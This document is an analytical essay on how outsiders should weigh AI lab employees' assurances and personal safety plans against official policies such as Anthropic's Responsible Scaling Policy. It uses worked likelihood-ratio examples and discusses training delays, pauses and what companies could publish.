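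Anthropic's published statements were much weaker than what these people remember. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities and explained why it had held Claude back, but it promised nothing about future releases.

The two disputes are connected because Habryka was asking employees about the frontier when they told him that the RSP bound the company. They contrasted the RSP with any vague promises about capabilities and said he should hold Anthropic to it. Ruben Bloom, who says employees gave him the earlier assurance in 2022, describes the same sequence, in which the company abandoned the first reason to trust it, offered the RSP as the next, and then abandoned that too.

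The pause commitment was in writing, so anyone told that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound Anthropic could have found the amendment procedure in the same document. People who heard about the frontier in conversation had no document to compare with what they were told.

### What the assurances were worth

An employee can sincerely claim more for a policy than its text guarantees. The employees who used the mast metaphor were probably describing how they and their colleagues saw the RSP, and many of them may have been as surprised as anyone when it changed. But no individual researcher could stop the board from amending it, so their sincerity was weak evidence of how long it would last.

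Suppose an outsider in 2023 thought the pause rule had a 30% chance of surviving until it was needed. Suppose also that an employee would vouch for the rule 90% of the time if it was going to survive and 80% of the time if it wasn't, since employees believed in it either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so one assurance raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 33%.

Twelve such assurances would raise the estimate to about 64% if they were independent, but they weren't, because the employees had all read the same document and talked to each other. If the other 11 employees were only repeating the first, their assurances should have left the estimate at 33%. Habryka was right to treat a dozen conversations as strong evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed, but they were much weaker evidence of what the company would do.

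Critics and employees have since argued about which words Anthropic should use. Habryka objected when Thomas described the company as "committed" to a promise in version 3.0, and Mowshowitz thinks "intending" is the honest word. Another commenter suggested calling such a plan Anthropic's policy, since a policy is more than an intention but can still change. That seems the best of the three. Bowman would then have said that Anthropic's current policy is to pause if it can't adequately reduce a risk, which few readers would have mistaken for a guarantee.

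### Whether the same could happen at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can amend their policies too, so an employee's assurance about either policy could go out of date. Most of the published policies include conditions for halting development, and staff at any of those companies could quote these conditions without mentioning that the company can change them.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy under similar pressure, but it waited until its models were near or past the thresholds, while Anthropic acted before reaching the levels that worried it most. Both companies reconsidered their rules when following them was about to become burdensome, which is when an outsider would most want to rely on them.

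There is less evidence that employees at other labs have overstated how binding their companies' rules are. The closest parallel at OpenAI is its pledge of computing power for the superalignment team, but the company itself made that promise, and the dispute was over what the wording meant. At Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah was more careful than Anthropic's employees had been, and wouldn't let his interviewer call the company's plans commitments.

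Anthropic may have been unusually prone to this problem because it had presented the pause as a central feature of its policy and employed many people who cared about it. Those employees also talked a lot to outsiders who cared just as much. If a company's staff said little about its safety policy, fewer people would feel betrayed by a change, but the policy would be no harder to amend.

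## Weighing a personal plan against the official policy

Anthropic's employees described the 2023 pause rule accurately, but many were wrong about how long it would last. Because the same statement can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another, readers need to know which question they are asking before they compare a personal safety plan with the official policy.

### Which source suits which question

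The table covers four questions that outsiders often ask. Besides the plan and the policy, it includes things a company has already done for safety at the expense of money, time or its lead over competitors.

| Question | Best source | What the other sources add |
|---|---|---|
| What has the company undertaken to do? | The current official policy | Past conduct shows whether the company keeps its undertakings; a personal plan may explain an unclear passage |
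| What will it do when a model reaches a threshold? | Costly past conduct in a similar situation | The policy shows what the company would have to amend first; a plan shows what some staff will argue for |
| What do its researchers believe? | Personal plans, petitions and colleagues' replies | Resignations show how strongly some people hold a belief; the policy adds little, because the leaders adopt it |
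| What will they work on next? | Personal plans, especially details of new teams | Published goals, such as those in Anthropic's Roadmap, and the record of which projects the company finished |

A company is more likely to praise a safeguard it doesn't care about than to give up revenue for it. Dario Amodei's decision to hold back the first version of Claude in 2022 probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. No scaling policy required it, since the first one was still a year away.

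Many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. It was good evidence of what Amodei would give up in 2022, but poor evidence of whether Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. Past conduct also becomes a less reliable guide over time, especially once a company has far more customers and investors.

Employees know best what they and their colleagues think, but their opinions are a poor guide to what their leaders will do. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Six of the newspaper's sources said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and feared that a joint agreement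 to slow down could raise antitrust concerns. In late November, staff at both companies accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarizes an Axios report.

Personal plans are also weak evidence about other companies. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports hearing from a credible source that when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, its staff believed other top companies had already worked out similar techniques, when those companies were well behind. If a plan's author argues that their employer must keep going because competitors are close, the argument may rest on a guess.

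### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real company. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a developer will delay a model until a named safeguard is ready. Companies sometimes do this. Anthropic has put off general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

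The reader starts with a 30% chance that the developer will delay, perhaps because developers in similar positions have delayed about three times in ten. Likelihood ratios are easiest to apply to odds, and a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The reader then finds a post in which the developer's safety lead says the company will wait. If such a post is 1.5 times as likely from a company that is going to delay as from one that isn't, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 to get 4.5 to 7, which is 4.5 chances out of 11.5, or 39%. The reader repeats this step for each new piece of evidence.

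| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% |
| The safety lead's post | 1.5 | 39% |
| A colleague's similar post | 1.1 | 41% |
| An official requirement that the company can amend | 2 | 59% |
| An earlier costly delay | 4 | 85% |

The safety lead's post gets a low likelihood ratio because safety leads often write such posts even at companies that don't go on to delay. If 60% would publish one at companies that delay and 40% at companies that don't, the ratio is 1.5. The colleague's post adds almost no further evidence, because the colleague probably heard about the safeguard in the same meetings.

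The official requirement gets a ratio of only 2 because companies can change their requirements at short notice. In May 2025, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirements about a week before announcing ASL-3 protections. The requirements no longer covered theft by employees who had any access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't sure. If the company couldn't change its requirement, the ratio should be much higher. With a ratio of 10, the final estimate would be 97%.

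The earlier delay gets the highest ratio because few companies would accept the cost unless they took safeguards seriously. A ratio of 4 depends on the same people still running the company and on another delay costing about as much as the last one.

Now suppose there are five similar posts by the developer's employees. A careless reader counts each of them at 1.5, as if every author had reached the view alone. The five ratios multiply to about 7.6, which raises the estimate from 30% to 76%. A careful reader who counts the first post at 1.5 and the other four at 1.1 reaches only 48%. Adding the policy and the earlier delay brings the careless reader to 96% and the careful one to 88%. The careless reader therefore sees a 4% chance that the company will go ahead without the safeguard, a third of the careful reader's 12%.

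Similar posts deserve more weight when their authors know different things. An engineer building the safeguard and a manager setting release dates could each have learned independently that the company planned to wait. A ratio near 1.5 for each might then be fair.

Changing one ratio at a time shows which evidence matters most. If the reader decides that the earlier delay wasn't very costly and lowers its ratio from 4 to 1.5, the final estimate falls from 85% to 68%. Keeping that ratio at 4 but ignoring both posts would lower the estimate only to 77%, so the reader would do better to investigate the delay than to study the wording of the posts. The starting estimate also matters. A reader who began at 10% would end at 59% on the same evidence.

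### Judging how costly a delay was

It is hard to tell how much a real delay set a company back. When Amodei announced Anthropic's latest training delay on November 30, 2026, he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

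Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece on a technology blog, objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

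The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's announcement is weak evidence about what the delay cost. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the filing for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

Anthropic seems to have given up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is his own estimate, but four months is a long time when the leading labs are so close together.

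Anthropic gave up much less in February 2025, when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test whether the model could help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei found the delay painful because competitors were hurrying to release models and he was closing a funding round. But the tests took less than a week, and Anthropic released the model after finding it less capable than the team had feared. This is some evidence that Amodei will wait for a test result, and weaker evidence that he would wait months for a safeguard.

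OpenAI's pause in August 2026 raises a different problem, because outsiders can hardly tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for bad runs. If companies often gave that excuse, a careless company would be almost as likely to pause as a careful one, and the likelihood ratio of a pause would be close to 1.

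OpenAI's new monitoring is harder to explain as an excuse because it continually uses computing power. Liu reports the company's estimate that the monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

A halted release is also easier for outsiders to notice than a training run that hasn't started. On September 28, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This halt is probably better evidence than the August pause about whether OpenAI would hold back another model. It also suggests that researchers' objections can affect a launch, but it doesn't show how often they do.

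### When the sources conflict

An employee may describe a stricter rule than the official policy contains. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop." Outside two narrow situations, the RSP commits the company only to "strongly consider pausing." Amodei's statement deserves more weight than the same statement from a researcher, because he could order the company to stop. But the policy is still the source to quote for what Anthropic has committed to do.

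Amodei's condition also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice, and then stop, if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely.

When a less senior employee posts a rule stricter than the official policy, its value as evidence of future policy depends on why the rule isn't already there. If the employee is about to propose it, the post slightly raises the chance that the company will adopt it. If the employee has already proposed it and been turned down, the post is evidence that the company won't adopt it.

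An account laxer than the policy often deserves more attention, because a company and its supporters rarely gain by playing down its promises. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the companies' commitments as a kind of "minimum viable product," a rough first version that they would try out and revise. He published this in December, fourteen months before Anthropic adopted the policy rewrite he had led.

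Someone who took Karnofsky's article seriously in 2024 would have relied less on the official requirement. In the worked example, lowering the requirement's ratio from 2 to 1.2 reduces the final estimate from 85% to 77%. But a lax post doesn't excuse a breach, because the company should follow its policy until it changes that policy.

If the official policy doesn't address a question, a personal plan may be the only written account, and readers may be inclined to treat it as the policy. The company may not have decided, or may not have published its decision. Either way, readers have no official requirement to count in their estimate. In the worked example, the estimate is then 74%, or 41% if the company has no costly delay in its past.

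Amodei announced Anthropic's new waiting period in an essay before the company put it in the RSP. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, so a reader can accept that Anthropic is doing this now without expecting it to last.

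### Common errors of reading

Readers often mistake a statement of what should happen for one of what will happen. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anyone who mistook that proposal for Anthropic's own plan would think the company's wait is more than four times as long as it actually is.

A personal plan is easier to mistake for a company commitment when the author writes "will" and means "should." In *The Checklist*, Bowman writes of the first stage that "Most of the work that we have to do will take place here." In context, this describes what success requires and when. It doesn't commit Anthropic to doing the work. A quick test is to replace "will" with "would need to." If the meaning stays the same, the author is probably not making a forecast.

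Crediting or blaming the company for one person's view is also a mistake. Some Anthropic staff urged a pause in September 2026, but Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic therefore doesn't deserve credit for wanting a pause, and the staff who want one aren't to blame for his decision.

This error is more likely when people use the same word to mean different things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country reach a given level of capability. Amodei uses it to mean giving safety work more time without halting training. Two employees who both support "pacing" may therefore want very different things from their employer.

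Old plans can mislead readers even if every sentence was accurate when written. In 2024, when the policy was still organized around ASL tiers, Bowman opened his first chapter with "You are here" and placed Anthropic's best models at ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps early ASL-4. A reader can give an old post less weight by moving its likelihood ratio towards 1. A post that deserved a ratio of 1.5 when it was new might deserve 1.1 two years later, unless the author has recently repeated the claim.

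Quoting a plan without its disclaimer can make a personal opinion look like a company statement. For example, the headline "Anthropic doubts it is good for the world" would turn the personal worry that Carlsmith published into an admission by the company. Quoting reassuring sentences this way causes the same problem, but company staff have less reason to correct it. A fair quotation includes the date and the author's name, job and disclaimer.

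### Whether employees should have to speak for their company

Some employees think outsiders already hold them too responsible for what their employer does. The Anthropic researcher who feared that a casual remark would become a "soft commitment" also wanted people to stop treating staff as "one of Anthropic's many faces," and asked critics to discuss a question for longer before turning to what Anthropic should do about it.

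Dean Ball, who says OpenAI doesn't tell him what to write, no longer thinks aloud in public. If many employees do the same, outsiders will still see finished arguments but not the tentative ones, which often show more clearly what a company's staff are unsure about. A policy specialist who joined the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic* similarly thought that people who have never worked under strict confidentiality underestimate how hard it is to speak publicly, and that hostile reactions would make employees even less willing to try.

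Critics reply that companies benefit when their employees reassure people. An employee can calm a critic or attract a recruit without the company promising anything, and if the assurance turns out to be wrong, the company can say it was only a personal view. Several people felt that Anthropic had benefited in this way from its staff's statements about pausing.

A company can also benefit from its employees' alarm. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the two companies saw Coxon's resignation post as an opportunity to highlight their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

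Other critics mainly want the company to speak for itself. One, in the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, wanted to hear more from employees partly because the RSP left so much to Anthropic's discretion. The critic asked what Anthropic would do if a model seemed very capable overall and a test showed it was excellent at inserting backdoors (hidden ways into software). Because the company makes such decisions on everyone's behalf, the critic thought it owed humanity a clearer account of how it would make them. Another commenter had no strong views on what ordinary employees should say, but expected more from the communications and policy teams, because Anthropic pays them to explain its position.

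The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wants a researcher's forum comment to serve as Anthropic's plan. People use such comments that way mainly because the company hasn't published a fuller plan.

It seems fair to hold employees responsible for the accuracy of what they report and predict, but not for decisions they don't control. An employee who writes "we will pause" has made a prediction and should expect questions if the company doesn't pause, whereas "we should pause" is only an opinion. An employee who uses the company's policy to dismiss a critic also takes on more responsibility than one who is thinking aloud, because the critic may stop objecting as a result.

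### What a company could publish

A company could end much of this uncertainty by publishing an official plan for the whole transition to superhuman AI, with its commitments, current intentions and hopes labeled separately. If it had no plan for the last stage, as Evan Hubinger said of Anthropic, it could admit that officially. Outsiders would then have less reason to infer the company's plan from its employees' essays.

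The company could also say in one sentence whether its leaders have read an employee's plan and which parts they accept. That would be more useful than anything a reader can infer from the acknowledgments.

A lab could keep a list of earlier statements that no longer apply, including informal ones. *Asks for Anthropic* called on the company to confirm whether the RSP had replaced its old policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. When a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team invited outsiders to suggest improvements, one of them also asked the company to publicly clarify its commitments. The team member had warned that they probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private, so an official list would have been a better place for the answer.

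A public log of delays would make it easier to judge what a company gives up for safety. For each delay, the company could list the original date, the safeguard it was waiting for and the criteria for calling that safeguard ready. Embedded evaluators could check the log. Amodei proposed them partly so that someone could verify whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

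Employees also need to know what they may say. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at OpenAI has been "left guessing where the line is" since the October dismissals. If the company published its rules, employees could write with less fear, and outsiders could better judge what employees' silence meant.

All this would take work. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said he would be happy to see the company share more of its thinking in many cases, but that this would add to the work of already overloaded teams. He strongly supported keeping pretraining information secret, and saw no compelling argument that publishing it would help safety. A company could publish almost everything suggested here without revealing how it trains its models, although competitors might learn something about its schedule from a log of delays.

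Mowshowitz gives a better reason for doubt. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law, which he takes as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and another for real use whenever it finds that necessary. To earn outsiders' trust in its plan, a company would have to let evaluators see enough to contradict it and let them publish their findings.
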